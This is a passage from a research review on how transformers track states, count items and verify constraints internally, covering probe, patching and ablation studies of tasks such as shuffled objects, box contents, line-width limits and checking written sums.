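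They found no evidence for the sequential or the parallel algorithm. The absence of the sequential algorithm is little evidence about which algorithms transformers tend to learn, since it would need 99 layers for 100 actions and Pythia-160M has 12. The absence of the parallel algorithm is stronger evidence, at least for three objects, because a fixed number of layers would be enough. A model could first compute the parity at every position and then count the rotations, forwards where the parity so far is even and backwards where it is odd. The parity-associative models computed the parity but then merged stretches instead of counting rotations.

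This is the best evidence so far for tree composition in trained transformers, and it is partly causal. Li and colleagues call their signatures necessary but not sufficient. Prefix patching restores every position up to t at once, so it shows how far to the right the relevant information has moved but not which position holds it. They also deleted single positions, and the positions that mattered grew sparser from layer to layer, as in a tree. Neither experiment directly tests whether the stored value is the effect of one stretch, which would mean swapping in the result for a stretch from an unrelated sequence and predicting the new final order. The second part of the parity-associative algorithm also remains unclear. Different training runs represented it differently, and with five objects the researchers could link the clusters they saw only to the place of one object.

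### Depth and length

The theory of automata had suggested tree composition before anyone found it in a trained model. Liu and colleagues used it to prove that logarithmic depth is enough for any finite automaton. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, give a version that returns a verdict. For any regular language, some causal transformer with

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers accepts exactly the valid strings among those of length n. This comes to 29 layers for 64 symbols and 33 for 128. Merging itself would take only six or seven rounds, so most of these layers do the bookkeeping, such as working out which positions have to merge next and clearing old values from the residual stream.

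These constructions assume attention that selects positions outright. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, show that ordinary smooth attention and rounded activations are enough. Their transformer also merges stretches in a binary tree and answers True or False at the end. They warn that their result overestimates what models learn, because transformers are hard to train on automata.

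Merrill and Sabharwal tested the relation between depth and length by training transformers with 6 to 24 layers on the even permutations of five objects, again with a label at every position. They recorded the furthest position at which the best model of each depth was at least 95% accurate. The results fit the line

depth = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

with an r² of 0.93. By this formula, 12 layers reach about 55 actions and 24 layers about 310. A strict running state would gain a single action with each layer, so the steep rise counts against it and is what tree composition predicts. Extra width helped far less. At a depth of six layers, doubling the size of the vectors added only about seven actions. All of this comes from the models' answers, however, and a good fit to a curve can't show what the layers do.

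Liu and colleagues had earlier trained shallow transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 symbols, and the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on each. They did not claim that these models had learned any particular construction. But in a task about moving along a line with walls at both ends, they found attention heads that locate the most recent collision with a wall. Nothing before that collision matters, so the model can skip most of the history. This is a form of retrieval, and it becomes more important in tasks that resemble ordinary language.

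### Boxes in pretrained models

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied pretrained models without further training. They adapted a task by Kim and Schuster in which a text describes the contents of seven boxes and then describes changes to them. A shortened example might read: "The key is in Box 0, the cup is in Box 1, the hat is in Box 2. Put the coin into Box 1. Move the hat in Box 2 to Box 1. Remove the cup from Box 1. Box 1 contains the". The model should continue with the coin and the hat.

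If a model updates a representation of the world as it processes a text, the location of every object should be available at the end of the text. Tang and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of 100 possible objects to predict its location from the final token. In CodeLlama-13B, a model trained largely on code, these global probes were right for fewer than 30% of the objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12% for guessing among the eight options. Local probes, which only had to identify whether an object was in the box named in the question, reached nearly 90% accuracy. A third set of probes could detect whether an object was mentioned in the text at all. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

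The gap between 30% and 90% exaggerates the contrast, because the local probes chose between two answers and the global probes between eight. The researchers put chance at 50% for the local probes, but the dataset has a question for each of the seven boxes, and an object is in at most one of them, so a probe that always answered "not in this box" would be right about 86% of the time.

Other figures from the same study are stronger evidence. At the final token, the local probes detected 63% of the objects in the queried box, and 57% of their predictions were correct. When Tang and colleagues probed for a box's contents just after an operation had changed them, the probes detected 29% of the objects, and only 13% of their predictions were correct. CodeLlama-13B therefore seems to assemble a box's contents mainly after the question has named the box. *A Implies B* reported similar "lazy" behaviour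 in logic puzzles.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant operations in parallel once it reaches the question, which makes this pooling in the form of retrieval. If the model instead applied the operations one after another, using a layer or two for each, earlier contents of the queried box should be readable in earlier layers than the final contents. The researchers trained probes for these earlier contents and found no such order. All the contents were most readable in about the same layers, and the probes read the earlier contents less accurately than the final ones.

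For the PUT operation they traced the retrieval through four groups of attention heads:

1. At the box number in "Put the coin into Box 1", early heads record where in the text the object of that phrase stands.
2. At the box number in the question, heads in the middle layers attend to the earlier mention of the same box and pick up this positional information.
3. Other middle-layer heads carry it to the final token.
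4. Late heads use it to attend to the coin and raise the score of "coin" as the next word.

A very similar circuit processes the original description of the boxes. The two circuits share many heads in the last two steps and few in the first two, but patching showed that both pass on positions along the same directions in the residual stream. Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the three models, gave largely similar results.

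The gathering at the end thus relies on some earlier processing, which has already tied the object in each phrase to a box. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes a similar division in a smaller version of the task. The models it studies fetch the object directly from its first mention in the text, while information about the boxes passes through several intermediate positions.

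### A removal tag that ignores the box

REMOVE is harder to explain by retrieval, because the model has to leave something out. Tang and colleagues compared the scores of possible answers with and without a removal phrase. In CodeLlama-13B, the phrase raised the scores of most objects but raised the removed object's score less, so that object fell in the ranking. It also fell, though not as far, when the removal was from a box other than the one in the question.

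The researchers then looked for a stored mark that an object had been removed. Probes could distinguish "removed" from "present" and "never there" at both the object's name and the box number in the removal phrase. To find out which location the model uses, the researchers erased the directions that the probes relied on, one layer at a time. When they did this at the object's name in early layers, the model listed the removed object again. Doing it at the box number had no such effect, although the probe there was more accurate.

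The tag that matters therefore records that an object has been removed, but not from which box. This is enough in the original dataset, because no two objects share a name and every removal names the box that actually holds the object. Tang and colleagues predicted that the model would fail where the box makes a difference, and wrote 300 texts for each of three such cases. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object, and the share of these failures that disappeared after the researchers erased the tag at the most effective layer.

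| Case | CodeLlama-13B: object left out | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: object left out | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it, and the question is about the box that does | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and the text removes one of them | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach and then puts it into another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

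The analysis predicted errors that existing tests had missed, which is unusual for an analysis of a model's internals and is good evidence for the tag. The case with two pills is probably the clearest, since someone who reads "Remove the hat from Box 0" when the hat is in Box 3 might reasonably suppose that the writer mixed up the boxes, and take the hat out anyway.

The prediction did not hold for Llama-3.1-70B, which almost never failed on the third case, so the 50% repair rate comes from only a handful of texts. This larger model seems able to let a later PUT override an earlier REMOVE. In CodeLlama-13B, erasing the tag repaired few of its failures on this case. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to put the two operations in the right order, which erasing a tag cannot help with. They could not trace how the tag lowers the object's score.

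The models were also not very good at the task in the form the researchers analysed. Without worked examples in the prompt, CodeLlama-13B gave a box's exact contents at most 29% of the time, even excluding empty boxes. Llama-3.1-70B managed between 26% and 56%, depending on the number of operations. With two worked examples, its accuracy rose to 91% for one operation and 57% for seven. Low accuracy is less of a problem for the probes for earlier contents, which used only texts that the model had answered correctly. But some of the ranking effects changed when the prompt included examples, and a model may do the task differently after seeing examples.

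### Why the two studies differ

Tang and colleagues suspect that the main reason is the wording of the task. Their operations name the objects they affect, whereas an instruction such as "swap the first two" does not. If the answer is already in the text, a model has less need to compute intermediate states.

This argument is convincing and can go further. In the boxes task, an object's final location depends only on the last phrase that mentions it. If the text last says that someone moved the hat to Box 1, the hat is in Box 1, whatever came before. Liu and colleagues use the term "memory unit" for a component that keeps only the latest value it received, and they show that a single transformer layer can simulate one. The boxes task amounts to a hundred memory units side by side. A model that finds the latest mention of each object needs no chain of updates, although Tang and colleagues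 describe the task as fundamentally sequential. This shortcut doesn't work for shuffled objects, because which object the action L moves to the front depends on every earlier action.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that transformers often don't need to track a state because they can look back at the whole text and retrieve what they need.

Besides wording, the two studies differ in how the models were trained and when they were asked for an answer. Li and colleagues trained their models on the task and asked for the order after every action, so the models needed an answer at every position. The pretrained models had no such training and were asked only at the end. Either difference alone could favour merging in one study and retrieval in the other. An experiment could separate the effect of wording from these differences by keeping the pretrained models and the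 single question but using operations that don't name any objects, such as "swap the contents of Box 1 and Box 3".

Tang and colleagues contrast their probe results for earlier states with Li and colleagues' models, which combine permutations through the layers. This contrast is weaker than it appears, because in tree composition the last position never holds an earlier state. In the example with eight actions, position 8 first holds the effect of the last two actions, then that of the last four, then the final order, so a search there for the order after action 5 or 6 would also fail. The better evidence against tree composition in the boxes task is that the probes could hardly read the updated contents at the operations themselves, and that the removal tags did not accumulate from one phrase to the next.

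### From a state to a verdict

Neither task requires the model to judge whether a string is valid. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that tracking a state, simulating a finite automaton and recognising a regular language are equivalent problems, and in principle a model that has the final state needs only one more lookup to accept or reject. The constructions by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Brösamle and Eckstein include this lookup. They show that a verifier can use tree composition for any regular language, including parity, where the limits on averaging make other solutions hard to learn.

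Training on verdicts alone may not produce tree composition, because a verdict does not show the intermediate states. Liu and colleagues revealed the correct order of five shuffled objects at only some positions during training. As the labels became sparser, transformers could fail to find a good solution, while LSTMs were unaffected. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports that transformers needed frequent information about the current state to follow shuffled variables in a running program. A verification task gives only one label per string, and that label usually distinguishes just two groups of final states. The models in which Li and colleagues found tree composition had 100 labels per sequence, each identifying one of 6 or 120 orders.

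The boxes study suggests that a pretrained model could reach a verdict by searching for the relevant items at the end, if the rule allows it. A rule such as "every opened file must be closed" might allow it, since the model could search for a closing statement that matches each file name. The removal tag shows how such a search can go wrong, because a model that records only that a file was closed would miss that the program later reopened it. The boxes task, however, doesn't reveal which box matters until the last few words. A prompt that states the rule before the string would let the model start checking from the first token, but neither study tested this.

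## Counting inside pretrained models: totals that are stored but not always used

Many validity rules depend on a count. A US phone number has ten digits, a password may need at least two symbols, and a style guide may limit lines of code to 80 characters. To check such a rule, a model needs a total N and a comparison, such as N = 10, N ≥ 2 or N ≤ 80. Whether brackets balance also depends on counts, although the bracket classifier uses proportions instead.

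In most studies of counting in pretrained models, the model has to give a total rather than judge whether a string is valid. These studies are still relevant to verification because a verifier would compare the total with the limit. But a total is a partial result only if the model uses it, and there is much more evidence that models store totals than that they use them.

### Adding up the tokens

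Language models receive tokens instead of letters. If the tokeniser splits "strawberry" into str, aw and berry, a question about the number of r's concerns characters that the model never receives one by one. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, points out that an exact count is still possible. If the tokens z₁ to zₙ join up to form the string x, then

#ₐ(x) = #ₐ(z₁) + #ₐ(z₂) + … + #ₐ(zₙ)

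where #ₐ is the number of times the character a occurs. Every occurrence lies in exactly one token, so the sum neither misses one nor counts one twice. For the letter r:

| | str | aw | berry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of r's | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Boman states this for ASCII characters, which include the unaccented letters and the digits. Other characters can take up several bytes, which a tokeniser may split between tokens. The identity also fails for combinations of characters. For example, "ra" occurs once in "strawberry" but in none of its three tokens, because it is split between str and aw.

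A vocabulary is finite, so a model could store the number of r's in every token as a lookup table. Each token's position would then hold a small count, and attention could pool these counts. Since attention takes averages, the model would also have to convert the average back into a total. The identity shows only that piecewise counting is possible, not that any model counts this way, and Boman reports no experiments.

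Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for such values in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". For each letter, they trained linear probes at three positions and tested them on tokens or words that the probes had not seen. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B:

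| Position | What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each token of the word | The letter's count in that token | Above 90% in early layers |
| Last token of the word | Its count in the whole word | Above 80% in most layers |
| Last token of the prompt | Its count in the whole word | Below 80% |

One would expect this pattern from the identity, with counts for single tokens and a total where the word ends. But the probes don't prove that the model adds the counts. Some words may be a single token, with nothing to add. A more specific test would change the count at one token's position and check whether the word's total changes by the same amount.

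The models' accuracy was also close to chance, at around 33% when the correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Qwen and Gemma nearly always gave the same number, usually 1, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly. Datta and colleagues then patched activations between prompts that differed in the word, the letter or both. Information about the word and the letter reached later positions from the middle layers onwards, but the researchers found no attention heads that specialised in carrying it.

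### Shifting the count at the items

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested more directly whether models use a stored count. They gave 205 models sequences of identical items, such as a, a, a, and increased the length until the models lost count. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 counted correctly up to 317 items, apart from a few isolated errors. Accuracy fell abruptly, typically from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch a tenth as long as the limit.

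The researchers then examined six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. At the prompt's last token, a linear probe in the early layers, with its output rounded, gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time. By the last layer, its accuracy had fallen by 20 to 50 percentage points. Changing the activations along the probe's direction to indicate a different count almost never changed the answer. Replacing the whole final-layer vector with one from another prompt, however, made the model produce the start of that prompt's answer. The last position therefore holds the answer, but the model doesn't read it from the probe's direction.

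When Dai and Fan instead shifted the count at all the item positions together, from the middle layers onwards, the answer in three of the six models moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item's worth of shift. Random shifts of the same size had little effect. The answer did not move in the other three models, and past a model's counting limit the effect fell to 0.1 or less per item.

This is causal evidence that some models use a count spread across the item positions. If the answer depended entirely on what the researchers shifted, the slope would be 1. The lower slopes suggest that the researchers captured only part of the representation, or that the models also use other information.

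Another swap gives a better idea of what the item positions hold. Dai and Fan replaced the activations at the last eight to twelve items with those from a sequence of a different length, starting at an early layer, and then continued the sequence. The models often continued from the other sequence's count, and the final answer matched that continuation exactly in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. If the last position simply averaged over all the items, exchanging a few of them for identical items should have had little effect.

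The item positions therefore seem to store the number of items so far. As with the nesting depth of a bracket string, a model could compute this number with either a running state or pooling.

When all the items are identical, the count rises with the length of the text, so a model could be tracking its position instead of counting. Dai and Fan therefore mixed the target item with distractors. Using probes, they could decode the count and the total length separately, along nearly perpendicular directions. Yet the models answered only 10% to 48% of these questions correctly, even at counts they handled reliably when all the items were identical. Checking a rule about the number of symbols in a password, for example, likewise requires a model to count one kind of character among others.

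### Correct probes and wrong answers

Several studies report that a probe can read the correct count while the model gives a wrong one, but they locate the failure in different places. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Yet in Llama-3.2-1B, a linear probe explained over 99% of the variation in the count from the first layer onwards. In Llama-3.2-3B, it explained over 99% through the early and middle layers and still explained 93% at the final layer.

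Venkatesh looked for the source of the wrong number with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which token the model would favour if it stopped there. In Llama-3.2-1B, the favoured number changed from 12 to 8 at the MLP in layer 14 of 16. In Llama-3.2-3B, it changed from 10 to 14 at the MLP in layer 26, close to the end. Venkatesh concludes that these MLPs overwrite a correctly stored count, and ablated them to test their role. In the smaller model, the ablation set the MLP's output to zero. For the larger model, the table shows the effect of replacing the MLP's output with its average output on lists of different words.

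| Apples in the list | Llama-3.2-1B, intact | Llama-3.2-1B, MLP ablated | Llama-3.2-3B, MLP ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

The ablation corrected none of the smaller model's wrong answers and made its one correct answer wrong. With the ablation, the larger model answered correctly for 8, 9 and 11 apples and was off by one for the other lengths, which better supports the claim that the MLP causes the error.

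It is less clear that there was a usable count to overwrite. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens favoured 12 before the MLP whether the list had 8 apples or 15, so over this range the MLP replaced one fixed number with another. The probe's task was also easy, because each apple was a single token and the position of the prompt's last token therefore determined the count. A list of nine apples and one banana can separate count from position, and all five models miscounted the apples in it. Qwen2.5-3B answered 10, which is the length of the list.

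The format also affected counting. Llama-3.2-3B counted ten apples correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them, whereas Llama-3.2-1B did not. Published results conflict on whether commas help Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.2-1B also counted ten 0s or ten 1s correctly, but not ten 7s. Venkatesh's mechanistic analysis used one prompt per condition, so these differences may not generalise.

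For letters, Datta and colleagues also place the failure in the last layers. They used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last two layers widened this gap by about 21 percentage points, and in Llama-3.2-3B the final MLP widened it by about 7.5. They interpret this as suppression of the correct answer. However, they analysed only prompts that the model got wrong, so the gap had to end up positive. The measurement shows which layers widen the gap, but not that the correct answer was more probable before those layers.

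Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, initially locates the failure in the output step itself. To score each possible next token t, a model multiplies the final residual stream vector h by a vector wₜ for that token:

scoreₜ = wₜ · h

If the count moves h by a distance δ along a unit vector u, the score of token t changes by δ(wₜ · u). In Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-410M, the cosine similarity between the count direction and each digit's vector was at most 0.032 in absolute value. Random directions would be about as similar, so moving along the count direction hardly changes which digit scores highest.

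Garcia then retrained only the vectors for the digits 1 to 9 in Qwen3-8B. For comparison, Garcia trained small changes to the attention weights in a separate version instead.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Correct when choosing among nine digits | Correct when generating freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Digit vectors retrained | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Attention weights adjusted | 96.0% | 83.1% |

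Retraining the digit vectors did not help with free generation, so Garcia concludes that they are not the whole problem and that attention also fails to bring the count to the output. The last row is compatible with this, but training the attention weights may have taught the model a new way of counting instead of enabling it to use a count it already had. The low similarity is also less surprising than it sounds, because Garcia's main probes read the count from an average over the positions of the counted items, whereas the output step reads the last position, and later layers would normally have to translate between the two.

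Dai and Fan's edits to the readable count at the last token had almost no effect, even at lengths where the models counted correctly. So a probe that reads the correct count when the model answers wrongly doesn't establish that the model had the right answer and failed to express it.

The difference matters for verification. If a model can use its stored count but cannot turn it into a digit, it might still judge correctly whether a list has ten items, because "yes" and "no" don't depend on the digit vectors. If it doesn't use the readable count at all, its verdicts should be as unreliable as its numbers. The main experiments in these studies had models produce numbers, so the results don't show which possibility is true.

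### One task, several kinds of failure

Even on the same task, models fail in different ways. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. The table shows results for five of the models. The fourth column compares accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items with accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15.

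| Model | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings | Even minus odd lengths | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | +40 points | A nearby even number |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | +24 points | A nearby even number |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | +10 points | Too high |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | +5 points | 11, 8 or 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | −24 points | Too low |

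Qwen 2.5 32B always counted lists of ten common words correctly, but it was right only 5% of the time for lists of eleven. Gradually losing track in longer lists could not cause such a sudden drop. Splitting words into more tokens doesn't explain the errors either, because all seven models did better on random strings, which used about four times as many tokens per item in the longest lists. But random strings are also easier to tell apart, so the comparison doesn't rule out every explanation based on the input.

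When the models were wrong, a linear probe at the answer position still gave the correct count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Probes trained to predict the models' wrong answers were less accurate, at 40% to 76%. The probes did not extrapolate to lengths outside their training range, so they may not have found a general representation of number.

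Ait Hou and colleagues then tested whether models with similar errors share a cause. Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 2 27B all tend to replace odd numbers with even ones. The researchers flipped the sign of a late MLP's output and halved its magnitude. Among odd-length lists that the models had miscounted, this corrected 20% of the answers in Qwen 2.5 32B and 25% in Qwen 2.5 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. In one Qwen test, the change corrected 84 answers but spoiled 182 others, so it lowered overall accuracy.

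Accuracy also depends on what the items are. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, had four models count addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers and emojis. The lists contained no duplicates or distractors, and vertical bars separated the items. The researchers measured the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst categories, then repeated the test with tags around every item.

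| Model | Gap, plain list | Gap, tagged items |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 points | 41.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.7 points | 25.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Kimi K2 | 6.3 points | 7.5 points |

Chance alone will produce some gap between the best and worst of six categories, so Kimi K2's gap is weak evidence. The gap for o3 is too large to dismiss as chance, but o3 generates reasoning before its answer, so the gap does not reflect a single pass through the network.

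Differences in the number of tokens don't explain the gaps. When Ríos-García and colleagues matched the lists by tokens instead of items, every model's gap was above 25 points. Three of the four models also put tags around the items more reliably than they counted them, which suggests that the difficulty is in adding up the items rather than telling them apart. The study did not look inside the models, but its results are evidence against a single internal counter that treats all items alike.

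### Checking a line against its limit

Counting works better in a task that is common in training data. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model that continues such a text has to decide whether the next word still fits. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. It is the closest case so far of a constraint check in a production model. If the line width is k, the line already has i characters and the next word needs j more, the model should start a new line when

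j > k − i

In one example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42, which leaves eight. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should predict a line break. A shorter word such as "tin" would fit. None of these numbers appears in the text, so the model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line and anticipate the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model reliably predicted the breaks at every width.

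The number of characters in a line is the sum of its tokens' lengths, so Boman's identity applies here with all characters counted instead of one letter. The model approximates this sum by pooling. Token lengths can be read from the original token vectors. In the first layer, several attention heads attend to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens. The amount of attention left on the line break roughly indicates how many tokens have passed. Each head converts this into characters at about four per token and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Probes at that stage are typically off by five characters, so the count is a good estimate but not exact.

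The model stores this count along a winding curve that lies mostly in six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between the averages. Moving along the curve corresponds to adding characters to the line. The researchers call the curve a *manifold*, a shape that looks like a straight line at close range but bends through a larger space. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable in only six dimensions. A single direction would require very long vectors to keep 150 counts apart, and one dimension per count would use up too much of the residual stream.

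The curve also makes it possible to compare the count with the line width. The vector at each line break stores the width of the line it ends, on a similar curve. Certain attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, match the two through the score

(Q cᵢ) · (K wₖ)

where cᵢ is the vector for a count of i, wₖ is the vector for a width of k, and Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. If both numbers lay along single directions, the score would simply grow with i and k. On curves, the matrices can rotate one set of vectors against the other so that the score peaks when i is slightly smaller than k. The head then attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the probe directions for the count and the width is at most about 0.25, but after a boundary head's rotation it comes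 close to 1 for the matching pairs.

A single boundary head can't always distinguish how many characters remain on the line. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17, for example. Other heads peak at different distances from the edge, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the relevant values. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When positions were scored using a boundary calculated from averages, a randomly chosen line break scored higher than a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time.

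Gurnee and colleagues tested this account with several interventions:

- They deleted the subspace that holds the character count. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. Deleting random subspaces of the same size served as the comparison.
- In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the average vector for the true count with the average vector for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break.
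- They did the same with the number of remaining characters, again with the expected effect on the line break.
- They inserted the characters @@ into the example without changing the length of the line. These characters mark positions in files that list changes to code, and some of the counting heads attend to them as if they were a line break. The inserted characters disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 other pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

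The evidence is unusually strong because it includes correct predictions of which changes would mislead the model. It also connects the stored count to a decision, which the studies of wrong answers could not do. In the terms of the first section, at each position the model pools token lengths into a partial result and compares it with another, the line width. The model has to compute both values, so this is not surface comparison.

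Gurnee and colleagues did not, however, establish how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles a next word that consists of several tokens. They made the most precise swaps on a single example. They also chose a task the model performs well, and they suggest this may be why the mechanism was so clear. The mechanism may therefore be little guide to how models count letters or list items, which they do badly.

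Claude also decides what to write next, rather than judging whether a finished text obeys the limit. One experiment came closer to such a judgement by asking the model which of two lines was shorter. Inserting @@ into one line could change the answer, apparently because the model measured only the text after these characters. The same length estimate seems to affect an explicit comparison, although the experiment did not trace how the estimate led to the answer.

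## Checking a sum: comparing written numbers instead of recomputing

Surface comparison lets a model check a written sum without redoing it. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found that four small language models rely heavily on this method, although all four could do the sums themselves. (Bertolazzi and Bernardi, another member of the group, also worked on the study of syllogisms with believable conclusions.)

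### One error, in either of two places

The four models have between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. The researchers gave them simple word problems with worked solutions and asked whether the reasoning was valid. In a typical problem, Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more, and the correct solution is "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The total appears twice, first as the result of the equation and then as the final answer. The researchers changed one of the two:

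- A *result error* gives "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples."
- An *answer error* gives "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

The dataset uses eight templates with different wording and has 6,000 pairs of prompts for each template and type of error. Only one prompt in each pair contains the error. A model gets a pair right only if it judges both prompts correctly, so a model that always answers "valid" scores zero. The last column of the table is for solutions with the same error in both places.

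| Model | Result error | Answer error | Same error twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

The researchers used *edge attribution patching* to find the circuits behind the verdicts on single errors. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. The method estimates the effect of patching each edge by multiplying the difference in activation between the two prompts by the rate at which the verdict's score changes with that activation. This avoids having to patch every edge in turn.

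For each template, the researchers used 5,000 pairs to rank the edges and the other 1,000 to determine how many edges were needed. Between 100 and 900 edges, less than 0.1% of the total, reproduced the difference in score between "valid" and "invalid" almost exactly. The model had judged all of these pairs correctly, so the circuits describe only successful checks.

They then looked for edges that recur across templates. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they kept 245 edges in the circuit for result errors and 53 in the circuit for answer errors. The two circuits share 49 edges, which is 0.92 of the smaller circuit but only 0.20 of all the edges in either circuit. In the other three models, the first measure ranges from 0.75 to 0.91 and the second from 0.30 to 0.80.

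Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that a single circuit detects both types of error. The 49 shared edges alone reproduce 79% of the score difference for result errors and about 83% for answer errors, which is better evidence for this conclusion than the overlap itself. In the Qwen model trained for mathematics, however, the two circuits share only 20 edges, which reproduce 47%.

### Consistency heads and the repeated error

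Most of the important edges are in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. Some of them connect attention heads that compare this answer with the result of the equation. Qwen's tokenizer splits 13 into two tokens, 1 and 3. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, attention in head 2 of layer 12 is strong between a digit of the final answer and the corresponding digit of the result if the two are the same. All the totals in the dataset, correct or incorrect, lie between 10 and 19, so only the second digits can differ. If one total is 13 and the other 16, attention between the 3 and the 6 is weak.

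The researchers call these *consistency heads* and list between two and six in each model. They also found heads with the opposite pattern, which attend strongly where the numbers differ.

Comparing the two totals can detect an error in just one of them without adding 5 and 8. It fails on "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." because the totals match.

| Result of the equation | Final answer | Do they match? | Verdict from the comparison | Correct verdict |
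|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13 | Yes | Valid | Valid |
| 16 | 13 | No | Invalid | Invalid |
| 13 | 16 | No | Invalid | Invalid |
| 16 | 16 | Yes | Valid | Invalid |

The consistency heads show the same attention pattern for the repeated error as for a correct solution. If the models relied only on these heads, they would never detect the error, but they got between 3% and 41% of such pairs right. The mathematics model did worst, although it was nearly perfect on single errors. Its high scores on single errors are therefore weak evidence that it had checked the sum.

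To test the heads' causal role, Bertolazzi and colleagues ran the models on repeated errors but replaced the consistency heads' attention patterns with those from prompts with only a result error. All four models then detected many more of the repeated errors. As a control, they replaced the patterns of the same number of randomly chosen heads. They also multiplied the inserted patterns by 3.1 to 3.4. Attention weights normally add up to one, so the patched heads had more influence than they could have in the intact model. The experiment shows that these heads can change whether a model detects an error, but it probably exaggerates their normal effect.

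### The correct result forms after the check

When the text stopped at "5 + 8 =", all four models continued with the correct total every time. They also computed it when the text gave a wrong one. A linear probe could read 13 from the model's later layers even when both written totals were wrong and 13 appeared nowhere in the text. This is the sign of recomputation described in the first section, but most of the verdicts did not reflect the correct total.

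Bertolazzi and colleagues explain this by the order of the layers. The consistency heads in Qwen-2.5-1.5B are in layers 12 and 13 of 28, while the circuit that computes the sum is mostly in higher layers. The model has therefore not yet computed the correct total when these heads run, so they cannot compare the written total with it.

The researchers tested this by making information from a later layer available in an earlier one. They took the residual stream vector after layer 22 at the first digit of the equation's result and added it to the residual stream in layer 1 at the second digit. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this raised accuracy on repeated errors by around 81 percentage points and reduced accuracy on result errors only slightly.

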